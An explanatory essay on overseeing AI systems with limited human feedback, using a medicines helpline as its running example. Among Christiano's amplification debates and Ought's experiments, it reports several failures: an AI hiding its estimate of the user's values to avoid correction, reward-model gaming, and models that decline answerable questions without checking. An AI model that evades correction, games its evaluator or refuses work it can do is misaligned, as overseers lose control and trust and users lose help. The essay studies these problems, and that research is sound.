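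His plan had three parts. The designers should reliably prevent active obstruction, work out whether this creates a "basin of attraction", and make the system competent enough to be inside it. Within such a basin, mistakes lead to corrections that bring the system closer to what people want. He expected that designers could prevent something as obvious as the bank hack, and did not think that one such mistake would put the system beyond correction. He thought Wei Dai's objection applied mostly to the third part.

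By this standard, the overseers who missed the second patient's warfarin were corrigible, because they were all trying to help and the pharmacist can still correct the procedure afterward. But the patient may still bleed, so the distinction is less comforting for a medical helpline than it might be for someone worried, as Christiano was, about AI systems that resist control.

Saunders similarly distinguished intending to leave the user in control from actually doing so. He doubted that an input size could be found that was both safe and sufficient, because overseers who read more might be competent but not intend to leave the user in control, while tightly restricted overseers might have safe intentions but lack competence. Unlike Christiano, he classified the bank example as a failure of intention, because the system had formed a rough model of the user's morals and then pursued it too hard.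 Avoiding that failure would require general caution about rough models, not special insight into this user.

### Harmless questions that combine badly

A group can also go wrong even when every member understands their own question. In Christiano's example, one member works out what the user wants and another works out what behaviour is best by those values. The first produces V*, an estimate of the user's real values V, and the second looks for the action that scores highest by V*. Suppose the user would correct the estimate if she saw it. The system would then stop pursuing V*, which is a loss by the standard of V*. Not showing her the estimate therefore scores better, even though no one in the group intended to deceive her.

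At the helpline, the reply to the first question might be "to get rid of her back pain tonight". By that standard alone, the best advice may be to take a full dose of ibuprofen, with no mention of bleeding, since a warning might put her off taking it.

Saunders suggested that the danger arises when the second question draws on a better understanding of the user than the first did. If so, it might be enough to use the same understanding for both, or to search less aggressively for the best action. Christiano disagreed. He thought the second question would never be reliably safe, however good the estimate. His rewording presents V* as only a best guess, which gives the group a reason to learn more about V.

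The same care has to extend to ordinary requests. Christiano would ask for a fast way to make toast along with its advantages and drawbacks, worked out at the same time as the method, rather than for the fastest way. An overseer planning backward from a goal has to recognise that a step like making sure a meddlesome human can't interfere is bad. He expected this care to require a larger tree, and he was not certain that a group could maintain it through every step.

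The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky raised a more general version of the problem in *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal*. He called the group a "Chinese Room Bureaucracy", after the philosopher John Searle's Chinese room, in which a person who knows no Chinese produces Chinese replies by following written rules. The person cannot use the room to order a favourite dish, because they don't know what the messages mean. Yudkowsky argued that good people can likewise apply their good intentions only to things they understand. If a group of people who know some algebra somehow invents an advanced method for training neural networks, he argued, no member can tell whether the group is using it for good or evil.

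Christiano agreed that well-meaning members do not guarantee a well-behaved group. He argued that bad behaviour comes from particular kinds of optimisation, such as searching for whatever scores highest by V*, and that designers can try to build the group without them. He thought the remaining disagreement was about how far people can break up intellectual work, and he wanted to test this on simple tasks. Ought's taxonomy includes a partial safeguard that lets a worker turn the entire tree of questions and answers into data and ask others to look for faults in it. But these reviewers must also examine the tree in fragments, so they may need the same ability that the group lacks.

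### Trying it with people

Wei Dai and Saunders hoped that experiments at Ought would help settle the argument, and Saunders joined the organisation in 2019. Ought (2018) describes two web applications for such experiments, Mosaic and Relay. Mosaic participants answer through chains of subquestions, while Relay participants can divide the work however they like. In the Relay experiment, people took ten-minute turns at mathematical problems. A participant in the discussion of *Solving math problems by relay* recalled that one problem about prime numbers clearly needed a fast test of whether a number is prime, which someone could write in ten minutes without understanding the rest of the problem.

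Most problems were harder to divide. According to Ought's *What we do and why* (2019), tasks of any interesting complexity required extremely large trees. In March 2019 the team switched from having participants produce answers in pieces to having them evaluate answers in pieces, partly because checking a solution is often easier than finding it, as with a sudoku.

In the new trials, a judge had to decide what the author of a music review thought of the album, but could read at most 650 characters. Two experts who had read the whole review proposed different answers, one honestly and the other to trick the judge. The experts could not lie about quotations. The judge could ask them up to six questions, and each question became a new contest with a different judge.

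Ought reported that it had not yet shown the method to work reliably. Participants did not develop good strategies through play, and even skilled ones misread questions or passages, so the team began giving the same piece of work to several people and taking a vote. One tree ran for more than two months without producing an answer, despite 42 subquestions and 195 assignments shared among 22 people. A later version had the two experts agree on a single branch to explore.

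The 650-character limit allows more than six times as many bits as Christiano already considered unsafe, so judges in the trials had far more information than a low-bandwidth overseer would have.

Ought also tried automating the splitting with GPT-2, a language model from 2019. Its system split questions, such as which of Ernest Rutherford's schools was founded last, into parts, looked up the parts on Google and combined the results. It answered about 30 per cent of a standard set of such questions correctly. On a separate set of estimation problems, the model's steps matched those of human demonstrators 15 per cent of the time. Ought called this weak initial evidence that training language models to split questions might be promising. It did not report how often the same model succeeded without splitting, so it is unclear whether splitting helped. GPT-2 was also far weaker than today's language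 models.

### Checking an argument one step at a time

Ought (2020) then ran a more tightly controlled trial with film reviews by Roger Ebert. An expert read a review and wrote a claim about it that was almost certainly true or almost certainly false. The expert supported the claim with subclaims and each subclaim with quotations, and a different expert added quotations as rebuttals. Participants saw one step without the others and estimated how likely its conclusion was, given the evidence. The group accepted a claim only if every step passed. Participants made 2,722 judgments in total.

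Ought compared three versions: the claim alone, the claim with quotations, and the full argument with subclaims. Afterward, it chose for each version the scoring rule that accepted the most true claims, as long as more than 80 per cent of the claims accepted were true.

| | Claim alone | Claim and quotations | Claim, subclaims and quotations |
|---|---|---|---|
| True claims accepted | 2 of 25 | 9 of 25 | 10 of 24 |
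| False claims accepted | 0 of 26 | 2 of 26 | 1 of 25 |
| Classified correctly | 55% | 65% | 69% |

Seeing evidence helped, but there is little sign that the extra layer of splitting did, since the last two columns differ by only one true claim and one false one. Ought drew no conclusion about that difference. The scores also depended heavily on the rule used to classify claims. Two other plausible rules for the full arguments gave accuracies of 59 and 55 per cent, compared with 51 per cent for calling every claim false. Participants disagreed widely about the same step, and tended to believe whatever claim they were shown.

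The mistakes are more informative than the scores, and several resemble the ones Wei Dai predicted. One false claim said that a film was about high-school activists. In the supporting quotations, the critic called the characters "kids" and "brats", meaning to insult immature adults. The rest of the review made this clear, but the evidence was too scattered for any short quotation to correct the impression. When Ought applied one fixed rule to all the full arguments, nine false claims got through. In eight of the nine, judges hadn't noticed that part of the claim had no evidence. The person writing rebuttals often couldn't help, because only quotations were allowed and a quotation can't show that evidence is missing.

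The same rule rejected twelve true claims. In six of these, the evidence was too indirect or ambiguous to fit into a small argument. For example, a critic may spend a paragraph making a film sound good without calling it good. Ought expected larger trees to help with such cases, and hoped that five-level trees would eventually do better than two-level ones.

However, a larger tree gives judges more chances to wrongly reject a true claim. The full arguments averaged 4.2 steps. If judges accept each sound step 90 per cent of the time, and their errors are independent, about 64 per cent of sound arguments of that length would pass. A five-level argument that branches at the same rate has about 152 steps, and almost no sound arguments that long would pass. For half of them to pass, judges would have to accept each sound step about 99.5 per cent of the time.

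## Misread and malformed questions

To judge an answer, the overseer has to know what the question meant. People who write to a medicines helpline misspell drug names, leave out doses and believe things that aren't true. A pharmacist who sees only the question and the answer can't ask them what they meant. A misread question is well formed, but the answerer or the overseer understands it differently from how the asker intended. A malformed question has no correct direct answer as written, because it is garbled, leaves out something essential or rests on a false assumption.

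| Fault | Helpline example | Who misreads it |
|---|---|---|
| Typing error | "How many hydrolazine tablets can I take today?" | The answerer or a spelling tool, by settling on the wrong drug |
| Ambiguity | "Can I have a drink with my tablets?" | The answerer or the overseer, by choosing the wrong sense of "drink" |
| Missing information | "How much paracetamol can I give my daughter?" | The answerer, by assuming an age, and perhaps the overseer too |
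| False assumption | "Which antibiotic will clear up my flu fastest?" | The answerer, by accepting the assumption, or a checking tool that objects to a sound question |
| Yes and no both mislead | "Can I stop doubling my dose now that I feel better?" | The overseer, by checking the literal answer and missing what it implies |

Most typing errors do little harm. In *Exploring Robustness of Multilingual LLMs on Real-World Noisy Data*, Aliakbarzadeh, Flek and Karimi (2025) tested nine fairly small language models on text containing real spelling mistakes from Wikipedia's edit history, and average performance fell by only 2.3 to 4.3 percentage points. But a mistake in a drug name matters more, because the rest of the sentence may not show which drug the writer meant. "Hydrolazine" is one letter away from hydralazine, which lowers blood pressure, and two letters away from hydroxyzine, an antihistamine.

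An AI answerer may not notice that a drug name in a question is invented. Mo, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *What's in a Name?*, attached real drug endings to invented stems and asked ten language models about the resulting names. The ending alone was often enough to make a model treat the drug as real. "Dimicillin", for example, was described as an antibiotic for bacterial infections.

A spelling tool that relies on a dictionary flags every name it doesn't contain, including those of new drugs. In *Detecting Misspelled Drug Names Using Transformer-Based Language Models*, Lu, McConeghy and colleagues (2026) trained two detectors to do better. They used the F1 score, which combines the share of misspellings caught with the share of alarms that are correct, and is 1 for a perfect detector. The best score was 0.86 on artificial misspellings of unfamiliar names and 0.70 on unfamiliar names from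 nursing-home records, which contained slips such as "Zorfan" for Zofran. Detecting a misspelling also doesn't reveal which drug the writer meant. Other slips contain no misspelling. The test cases in *Performance of Large Language Models Under Input Variability in Health Care Applications* include dropped words and homophones, such as "decease" for "disease".

When a question is ambiguous, the answerer and the overseer may each choose a reasonable meaning and still disagree. *Knowing but Not Showing* (Su and Cardie, 2026) sorts such questions by what the asker leaves open: the time, the identity of a person or thing, the version, the scope, the sense of a word, or the place. For instance, the answer to "Who was the president?" depends on the year.

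Sometimes a question's meaning is clear but a necessary fact is missing. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of someone whose dog was prescribed 5 mg of prednisone per kilogram, and who asks how much to give her without mentioning her weight. An answerer that replies with a dose in milligrams has made up a weight. An overseer who pictures an average dog may find that dose reasonable.

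False assumptions are common in ordinary questions. *Two Axes of LLM Abstention* (2026) uses questions from a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. About a quarter of these questions rest on a false assumption, and the models answered them as fluently as the sound ones. Asking a model directly whether a question's assumptions were sound helped little. One small model gave sound questions an average score of 0.93 and faulty ones 0.84.

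A weak checker can therefore do more harm than good. Suppose 500 of the helpline's 10,000 daily questions contain a false assumption, and a checker catches 80 per cent of them but also objects to 10 per cent of the sound ones. It will rightly correct 400 patients and wrongly correct 950. *Don't `Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About* (2026) argues that many benchmarks hide this problem because they contain a far higher proportion of faulty questions than people ask in practice.

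*XYBench* (2026) points out that checking the facts in a question also misses mistakes about method. For example, a patient might ask how to crush slow-release tablets to make them easier to swallow. Her question contains nothing false, but crushing the tablets can release the whole dose at once, so she needs a different way to take the medicine.

When "yes" and "no" would both mislead, the reply has to correct the question. If a patient asks whether she can stop doubling her dose, "yes" suggests that doubling it was fine, and "no" implies that she should continue. A pharmacist who checks only whether she should stop would approve the "yes". Overseers can cause the same problem by wording a query badly, which may lead to a misleading "no".

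### What a bare "no" leaves out

Suppose the patient who wrote "hydrolazine" takes hydroxyzine, and the answerer knows everything about both hydroxyzine and hydralazine. The pharmacist's verdict on the answer then depends only on how the answerer and the pharmacist each read the name.

| Answerer's reading | Pharmacist's reading | Verdict | What has happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hydroxyzine | Hydroxyzine | Yes | The patient gets the right answer |
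| Hydralazine | Hydroxyzine | No | The answer is accurate, but about the wrong drug |
| Hydroxyzine | Hydralazine | No | The pharmacist rejects a good answer |
| Hydralazine | Hydralazine | Yes | The patient gets instructions for the wrong drug |

To the developers, both rejections look like responses to a mistake about pharmacology. Training on these verdicts may make the answerer less likely to repeat accurate information, and it will not teach the answerer to notice the misspelling.

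Test scores can mislead in the same way. Huang, Barlacchi and Pezzelle (2026), in *Who is the richest club in the championship?*, used a language model to look for underspecified questions in standard question-answering tests. It classified between 16 per cent and more than half of the questions as underspecified. Accuracy improved when the researchers filled in the missing details and kept the same correct answers, so some of the apparent errors had come from the questions.

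A third reply, "cannot be answered as asked", lets the pharmacist report a faulty question. If all three replies are equally likely, each carries log<sub>2</sub> 3, or about 1.58 bits, compared with 1 bit for a yes or a no. In practice the gain is smaller. If the pharmacist approves 90 per cent of answers, and the rest are evenly divided between wrong answers and faulty questions, the average information per reply rises from 0.47 bits to 0.57. The gain comes entirely from the rejected answers, where the developers get one extra bit per reply and learn whether to look at the answer or the question.

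The extra reply doesn't cover a well-formed question that the answerer misread. The pharmacist would need another option for that, such as "answers a different question", which would raise the maximum to 2 bits. Neither option helps when the pharmacist misreads the question the same way as the answerer, as in the last row of the table.

Overseers also have to use the options as intended. In *Wrong with Confidence* (Sadi, Tasin and colleagues, 2026), two raters marked responses to factual questions as correct, incorrect or abstained. Under the rules, a response that only asked for missing information counted as abstained, but the raters marked many of these incorrect. Both raters scored 19 responses of this kind, and both marked all 19 incorrect, so their strong agreement hid the mistake. The team eventually changed 247 labels. Developers who trained models on the original labels would have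 been teaching them not to ask for missing information.

### Repairing the question

The simplest remedy is to add harmless misspellings of questions to the lookup table, as Saunders suggested. Each misspelled version is matched to a response already in the table, so nobody has to write a new one. But "Can I take ibuprofen with warfarin?" has nearly 2,000 versions with a single typing error, defined as adding, dropping or changing one character or swapping two neighbouring ones. A table of 10<sup>8</sup> questions of that length would grow to about 2 × 10<sup>11</sup> entries.

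A computer could store all the mistyped questions, but people could not check that every slip was harmless. At 30 seconds each, the checking would take about 800,000 years of full-time work. Some slips are dangerous, such as an extra zero that turns 20 mg into 200 mg. A table that accepted every one-letter slip would also match "hydrolazine" to hydralazine, without indicating that the patient might have meant hydroxyzine.

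The helpline can instead restate the question and ask the patient to confirm it: "You want to know how many hydralazine tablets, for high blood pressure, you can take today. Is that right?" Her reply takes none of the pharmacist's time, so the helpline can collect replies from 10,000 patients a day. If she confirms the restatement, the pharmacist can judge the answer against it, and a "no" from the pharmacist is then much more likely to mean that the answer is wrong.

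Restating the question works only if the restatement includes something the patient could recognise as a mistake. "You want to know how many hydrolazine tablets you can take" repeats the misspelling, and she will say yes whichever drug she takes. "You want to know whether you can stop doubling your dose" repeats the false assumption. Some patients will also agree without reading carefully.

An open question avoids putting words in the patient's mouth, but it takes more of her time. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, treat the choice between asking and answering as a calculation. Let b(θ) be the probability that the asker means θ, and let U(θ, a) be the value of response a if she does. The best the system can expect without asking is

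$$V(b) = \max_a \sum_\theta b(\theta)\,U(\theta,a).$$

A question q may receive various replies y. Each reply changes the probabilities to b<sub>y</sub>, after which the system can choose its response again. If c is the cost of asking, the question is worth asking when

$$\sum_y p(y \mid q,b)\,V(b_y) - V(b) > c.$$

### Whether to ask about "hydrolazine"

The patient who asked how many hydrolazine tablets she could take today also didn't give their strength. Suppose there is an 80 per cent chance that she means hydralazine and a 20 per cent chance that she means hydroxyzine. For either drug, there is a 60 per cent chance that her tablets are 25 mg and a 40 per cent chance that they are 50 mg. A right answer is worth 10 points and a wrong one costs 100. Declining to answer and telling her to ring a pharmacist is worth 0, and each detail the helpline asks for costs 1 point. (All of these figures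 are invented.)

| What the helpline does | Calculation | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Answers for 25 mg hydralazine | 0.48 × 10 − 0.52 × 100 | −47.2 |
| Declines to answer | 0 | 0 |
| Asks only for the drug, then declines | 0 − 1 | −1 |
| Asks only for the strength, then declines | 0 − 1 | −1 |
| Asks for both, then answers | 10 − 2 | 8 |

Neither detail is useful without the other. If the helpline learns only that the drug is hydralazine, it still has a 40 per cent chance of getting the strength wrong, and answering would lose 34 points on average. If it learns only the strength, answering would lose 12. The method in *Value of Information* looks only one question ahead, so it would decline to answer unless one of its candidate questions covered both details. The helpline could offer the four combinations as a multiple-choice question, or ask the patient to copy the name and strength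 from the label. Asking for both details at once is better than declining as long as she makes a mistake less than about 7 per cent of the time.

Some missing details don't affect the answer. If she had asked whether she could take a double dose tonight to make up for a missed one, the usual advice would be no for either drug at either strength. The helpline should answer that question straight away, even if the drug's name is unclear.

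The calculation depends on the answerer's estimate of how likely it is to be right. If it mistakenly gives 25 mg hydralazine a probability of 99 per cent, answering at once appears to be worth 8.9 points, more than asking. It will then misread the question without consulting the patient.

Dong and colleagues found that their method matched or beat the best alternatives in 18 of 20 conditions, in tests ranging from guessing games to medical diagnosis and online shopping. Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026) tested a related method on household tasks in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*. It satisfied 56 to 59 per cent of users' preferences, compared with 44 per cent for a system trained to ask questions, and did so with about a fifth as many questions. However, the users were simulated by language models, and real patients may answer less clearly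 or leave.

Nguyen-Hien and colleagues also consider that users can correct a mistaken answer afterwards, which often makes a clarifying question unnecessary. That is fine when someone has asked about the wrong film. But a patient who reads "up to four tablets" can't tell that the number is for a different drug, and a correction after she has swallowed them would come too late.

It also matters whose time a question uses. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) considers several tasks that share one person's attention. If an agent looks up a missing fact for one task, the person is free to help with another. The helpline has a similar reason to ask patients before asking the pharmacist.

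The answerer can also avoid asking by answering every likely reading and letting the patient find hers. For the hydrolazine question, that would give the pharmacist four answers to check instead of one. Or the answerer can state its assumption, for example "assuming that you mean 25 mg hydralazine", which a careful patient might notice is wrong. But *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (2026), which tested AI systems that research a question and write a report, found that stating assumptions did not guarantee better answers.

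Comparing answers to several paraphrases of the question needs no human time. Suppose the answerer takes "hydrolazine" to mean hydralazine 80 per cent of the time and another drug otherwise, choosing independently for each paraphrase. Across five paraphrases, its answers will refer to different drugs about two times in three, which reveals the ambiguity. But if it always chooses the more likely drug, all five answers will agree and the check will miss the ambiguity. A program that writes the paraphrases may also correct the spelling, and so pass the same misreading to all five.

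When nothing else works, the answerer can decline. This protects patients from wrong answers but is unhelpful when the question was answerable.

### How often AI systems notice

*AbstentionBench* tested 20 language models on more than 35,000 unanswerable questions from 20 datasets. Some had no known answer, while others were subjective, out of date, unclear, missing necessary information or based on a false premise. A model abstained if it declined to give a definite answer, for example by expressing doubt or pointing out what was missing. Another language model judged whether each response was an abstention, and agreed with human labels 88 per cent of the time. Abstention rates ranged from nearly 100 per cent on one set of questions with unknown answers to almost zero on a medical dataset.

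The researchers also found that two models trained to reason at length abstained 24 per cent less on average than the models they were built from. The reasoning models often expressed doubt while working through a problem but then gave a definite answer. A prompt that described when not to answer made the models abstain more often, but Kirichenko and colleagues doubted that this fixed the underlying problem. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) likewise found that reasoning models had internal information about whether a problem was solvable but failed to act on it.

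Some newer models detect faults much more often than those older ones. According to The Stack's *claude is much better at calling bull on nonsense prompts*, models from every vendor accepted nonsensical prompts at least half the time until late 2025. Newer Claude models then began to object to more than 70 per cent of them, and later to more than 90 per cent. *EarthRecord* (2026) includes 12 questions about satellite images that can't be answered from the available evidence. Over 36 runs, ten models abstained at least 30 times each, while Kimi K2.5 abstained 20 times and Gemini 3 Flash only 5.

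Models seem to find it harder to notice that an instruction is ambiguous than that an object is missing. *The Yes-Man Syndrome* (2026) used 6,069 instructions for robots to test six models that process images. The models abstained in 41.3 per cent of cases when the object in the instruction was missing, but in only 2.6 per cent when it was unclear which object the instruction referred to. In the GPT-5.4 family, more reasoning again led to less abstention.

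Models may also recognise an ambiguity without mentioning it. Su and Cardie tested ten models on 1,000 questions, 575 of them ambiguous. When told to judge whether a question was ambiguous, most models identified 60 to 80 per cent of the ambiguous ones. When told to answer the questions, even the models that most often asked for clarification did so for only about 5 per cent of the ambiguous ones. Giving the models relevant passages made them ask even less often. All ten models predate 2026, so these figures may not hold for current systems.

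Sadi and colleagues put 142 factual questions to five models in two versions, one complete and one that left out the person or thing the question was about. A question about Geronimo's tribe, for example, became "Of which tribe was this chief?" The models asked for clarification or declined to answer on 33.7 per cent of the incomplete versions. When they did answer, they were wrong 39.1 per cent of the time on complete questions and 52.0 per cent of the time on incomplete ones. Only 5.7 per cent of the answers to incomplete questions stated an assumption or mentioned that something was missing.

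An overseer could not have found the guesses by their tone either. Models hedged 27.3 per cent of their wrong answers to incomplete questions and 22.3 per cent of their wrong answers to complete ones, a difference that could be due to chance. A pharmacist who checked only hedged answers would miss most of the errors.

A high abstention rate isn't necessarily a good sign, because some models decline too readily. In *EarthRecord*, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra declined to answer in 38.8 per cent of runs on image-recognition questions, and in most of those runs it hadn't looked at an image. It declined 25 of these questions on all three attempts, and Claude Opus 5.5 answered 12 of those 25 correctly every time.

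*Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (2026) tested models on two versions of multiple-choice questions, one with the correct answer among the options and one with a wrong answer in its place. How often a model abstained depended much more on the model than on whether the correct answer was available. When it was, Astra abstained on 63.0 per cent of questions and GPT-5.6 Sol on 0.2 per cent. Removing the correct answer raised abstention by only 5 percentage points on average across eight models, and by 11 points for Astra. If half of all questions lacked a correct option, only about 54 per cent of Astra's abstentions would be justified.

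Developers can train models to ask for clarification. Using the method in *CLEAT* (2026), a system asked for it on 85.6 per cent of vague instructions. Across both vague and complete instructions, it correctly chose whether to ask or proceed 84 per cent of the time.

Asking the right question is a separate skill. *QuestBench* (2025) gives models problems with one missing fact and tests whether they can pick the question that would supply it. OpenAI's o1-preview picked correctly 98 per cent of the time on simple mathematics written as equations and 91 per cent on word problems, but only 50 per cent on logic and 42 per cent on planning. On longer tasks, *LHAW* (2026) found that GPT-5.2 asked unnecessary questions in 38 per cent of the trials in which it asked anything, while Gemini models asked too little in 31 per cent of theirs. The most common fault was packing several questions into one,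 which is a risk for a helpline that needs both a drug name and a strength.

An AI that asks for clarification also has to make good use of the reply. Kamiński, Galyukshev and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When Not to Answer*, built a detector that uses a model's internal activity to identify when a conversation does not yet contain enough information. With the detector controlling when to ask, the system completed almost as many tasks as it did with perfect knowledge of which turns were incomplete. But it did not reliably beat the same models without the detector, mostly because the models made poor use of the clarifications they received.

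## What a yes-no verdict tells a system in training

Even when the pharmacist and the answerer read a question the same way, a "no" doesn't always mean the answer is wrong. Pharmacists make mistakes, and since most of the answers they judge are right, even a fairly careful one may reject more right answers than wrong ones.

Suppose 5 per cent of the helpline's answers are wrong. An error-free verdict would then carry about 0.29 bits, as calculated earlier. But if the pharmacist misjudges 10 per cent of both the right and the wrong answers, then out of every 1,000 answers, the pharmacist rejects 45 of the 50 wrong ones and 95 of the 950 right ones. Only 45 of these 140 rejections, or 32 per cent, are correct.

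In general, if w is the share of answers that are wrong and e is the overseer's error rate, then

$$P(\text{no}) = w(1-e) + (1-w)e = 0.14,$$

$$P(\text{wrong} \mid \text{no}) = \frac{w(1-e)}{P(\text{no})} = \frac{0.045}{0.14} \approx 0.32.$$

The average information in a verdict is

$$I = H(P(\text{no})) - H(e) = 0.584 - 0.469 \approx 0.12 \text{ bits},$$

where H is the entropy formula given earlier for an error-free verdict. H(P(no)) measures how hard the verdict is to predict, and subtracting H(e) removes the unpredictability that comes from the pharmacist's own mistakes. The day's hundred verdicts now carry about 12 bits instead of 29.

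Training on these verdicts still pushes the answerer in the right direction on average, because the pharmacist rejects nine in ten wrong answers and only one in ten right ones. But it takes many more verdicts for the difference to show.

### Asking more than one overseer

One remedy is to have three pharmacists judge each answer and go with the majority. If they make mistakes independently, the majority is wrong only when at least two of them are:

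$$3e^2(1-e) + e^3 = 0.027 + 0.001 = 0.028.$$

The error rate falls from 10 per cent to 2.8, and a majority "no" is correct about 65 per cent of the time.

However, this uses three verdicts on every answer. A hundred verdicts cover only 33 answers, and the 33 majority decisions carry about 7 bits between them, less than the 12 bits from judging a hundred different answers once. It is cheaper to get a second opinion only on the rejected answers. A hundred answers produce about 14 rejections, so this takes 14 extra verdicts, and an answer that two pharmacists have independently rejected has an 81 per cent chance of being wrong. (The second opinion does nothing about wrong answers that the first pharmacist approved.)

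As in Christiano's three-agent vote, all of this depends on the mistakes being independent. Three pharmacists who learned the same outdated rule about a drug gain nothing by voting on it. Voting also helps less when only some of the mistakes are shared. Suppose that 4 of the 10 percentage points of error come from misconceptions that every pharmacist shares, and the rest from independent slips. A majority of three is then wrong about 5 per cent of the time, and adding more pharmacists cannot bring that below 4 per cent.

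### Searching when some replies are false

A false reply does more damage when each question depends on the previous reply. In the fourteen-question search for one dangerous answer among 10,000, a single false reply sends the search into the wrong half, and every later question is wasted.

*The Geometry of Generalized Binary Search* (2009) analyses the obvious fix of repeating each question and taking the majority reply. With a 10 per cent error rate, asking all fourteen questions seven times each finds the dangerous answer about 96 per cent of the time. But this requires 98 replies, nearly the whole day's allowance, and errors must be independent across repeats.

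A search with better-chosen questions needs far fewer replies. *Sharp Noisy Binary Search with Monotonic Probabilities* (2023) shows that a large search among n possibilities takes about (log<sub>2</sub> n)/C replies, where C is the capacity of the error-prone channel. For a 10 per cent error rate, C is 1 − H(0.1), or 0.53 bits per reply. The helpline's search would therefore need about 25 replies, though the formula is exact only in the limit of very large searches.

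Mathematicians study a neater version of this problem as the Rényi–Ulam game, which Alfréd Rényi and Stanisław Ulam proposed independently. One player thinks of a number from 1 to n, and the other tries to find it by asking yes-no questions. The first player may lie a limited number of times. *A simple solution to Ulam's liar game with one lie* (Osthus and Watkinson, 2007) gives a short strategy for the version with at most one lie.

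A counting argument shows how many questions the game requires. With q questions, the responder can lie on any one of them or not at all, which makes q + 1 possibilities for each number. Every combination of a number and a lie has to produce its own sequence of replies, and there are only 2<sup>q</sup> sequences, so

$$n(q+1) \le 2^q.$$

Five questions are too few for eight numbers, because 8 × 6 = 48 is more than 32. Six questions pass the test, because 8 × 7 = 56 is less than 64, and six are in fact enough.

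Suppose the pharmacist knows that answer 6 is the dangerous one out of eight, and gives one false reply by mistake. The search might go like this:

| Question | Reply | Still possible |
|---|---|---|
| Is it among 5, 6, 7 and 8? | Yes | All eight |
| Is it among 3, 4, 7 and 8? | Yes (false) | 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8 |
| Is it an even number? | Yes | 8 if every reply was true; 4, 6 or 7 if one was false |
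| Is it 4 or 8? | No | 6, 7 or 8, each with one false reply |
| Is it 8? | No | 6 or 7 |
| Is it 6? | Yes | 6 |

After the third reply, 8 is the leading candidate, and an ordinary search would have stopped there with the wrong answer. The fourth question both tests 8 and narrows down the alternatives. Once every remaining candidate implies that one earlier reply was false, the questioner can trust all later replies.

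Allowing for one lie doubles the number of questions here, from three to six. The increase is proportionally smaller in larger searches: 10,000 possibilities take 18 questions instead of 14, and a million take 25 instead of 20. A real pharmacist has an error rate rather than a guaranteed maximum number of mistakes, so these figures are optimistic.

*Deterministic and Probabilistic Binary Search in Graphs* (2015) describes a method from the information theorist Michael Horstein that suits overseers who err at a steady rate. After each reply, the questioner updates the probability of every possibility, then asks the question that divides the probability in half. The same idea helps in choosing which answers to send to the pharmacist during training.

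### How one bit changes a model

Most training on verdicts is a form of reinforcement learning, in which a model becomes more likely to repeat behavior that receives a reward. In the simplest version, the developers give each finished answer a reward of 1 for yes or 0 for no. *RAPID* (2025), which presents a training method for small language models, assumes a reward of this kind.

A language model writes its answer one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. For a question x and an answer with tokens y<sub>1</sub> to y<sub>T</sub>, a policy-gradient method changes the model's parameters θ in the direction

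$$A \sum_{t=1}^{T} \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1}).$$

Here π<sub>θ</sub> is the probability that the model gives to a token, and each term in the sum is the change that would make one token more likely. The advantage, A, measures how much better or worse the answer did than usual. A common way to calculate it is to have the model answer the same question several times and subtract the average reward from each answer's reward. If the pharmacist approves seven answers out of eight, each approved answer has an advantage of +1/8 and the rejected one has −7/8.

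The same A multiplies every token. Suppose an answer about warfarin has nine correct sentences and one that gives the wrong dose. A "no" makes all ten less likely, including the correct warning about bleeding. Even if the developers knew that exactly one sentence was wrong, they would need log<sub>2</sub> 10, or about 3.3, bits of information to identify it, and the "no" doesn't rule out any of the ten.

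Over many verdicts, the effects on the two sentences partly separate. The warning about bleeding also appears in approved answers, and approval makes it more likely again, while the wrong dose appears mostly in rejected ones. But if the model always writes the two sentences together, no number of yes-no verdicts on whole answers can show which one the pharmacist objected to.

Rewarding each step would locate the fault. *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (2025) compares outcome and process rewards on a task where a model has to find a path through a network. With an outcome reward, the model gets 1 only if the whole path is valid. With a process reward, it loses a point for each step between places that aren't connected and gains one for reaching the target. Scoring each step is easy when a program can look up the connections. In ordinary writing,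 it is harder to tell whether an unfinished answer is on the right track, which *RAPID* cites as a reason process rewards may not work well. At the helpline, marking every sentence would also mean ten judgments per answer instead of one.

### Christiano's proposals for efficient feedback

In Arbital's *Efficient feedback*, Christiano discussed how to get more out of scarce human judgments, using a question-answering system as his main example. Developers usually trained such systems to imitate answers that people had written. They can reuse the same questions and answers for every new model. But this method treats any answer unlike the human one as worthless, so a system never learns to give a plain, formulaic answer when that is the best it can do, or to admit ignorance of something every person knows.

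Judging the system's own answers avoids this, but those judgments are less reusable. A different system gives different answers, and even the same system changes its answers as it learns, so people have to keep judging new ones.

Christiano's first suggestion was to train an evaluator to predict people's ratings and let it supervise the answerer, with both learning at the same time. Researchers now usually call such an evaluator a reward model. After the pharmacist has rejected several answers that recommend ibuprofen to people on warfarin, the evaluator may reject the next one without help, and it can judge all 10,000 answers a day. By learning from many similar answers, it can also average out some of the pharmacist's random slips, but not a misconception, because the pharmacist makes the same mistake every time and the evaluator learns it as a rule. The answerer may also learn to write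 answers that score well with the evaluator without being right.

He was unsure whether the evaluator should give absolute scores or compare several answers. Comparisons still work when the system improves, whereas a fixed standard has to be made stricter. If the share of wrong answers falls from 5 per cent to 1, then by the entropy formula even an error-free verdict carries only 0.08 bits, because almost every verdict is a yes. A pharmacist who says which of two acceptable answers is clearer can still convey up to one bit.

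Christiano also suggested combining the verdicts with developers' large amounts of other data, which may include the human-written answers and answers nobody has judged. Machine-learning researchers usually study the case where labelled examples are scarce. He pointed out that here developers may have plenty of them, while judgments of what this particular system does are scarce. He wanted to make those judgments easier to obtain, partly because he thought training methods with more human involvement tend to be easier to control.

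Developers can also do without an evaluator and train the answerer directly on stored verdicts. The simplest way is to train it to reproduce the approved answers, which makes no use of the rejected ones. Kahneman–Tversky optimisation, a method from 2024, uses both. It makes approved answers more likely, and rejected ones less likely, than they were for a fixed earlier copy of the answerer. It doesn't need two answers to the same question, so it suits a helpline where the pharmacist sees each question once, though each verdict still applies to a whole answer.

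### Choosing which answers to judge

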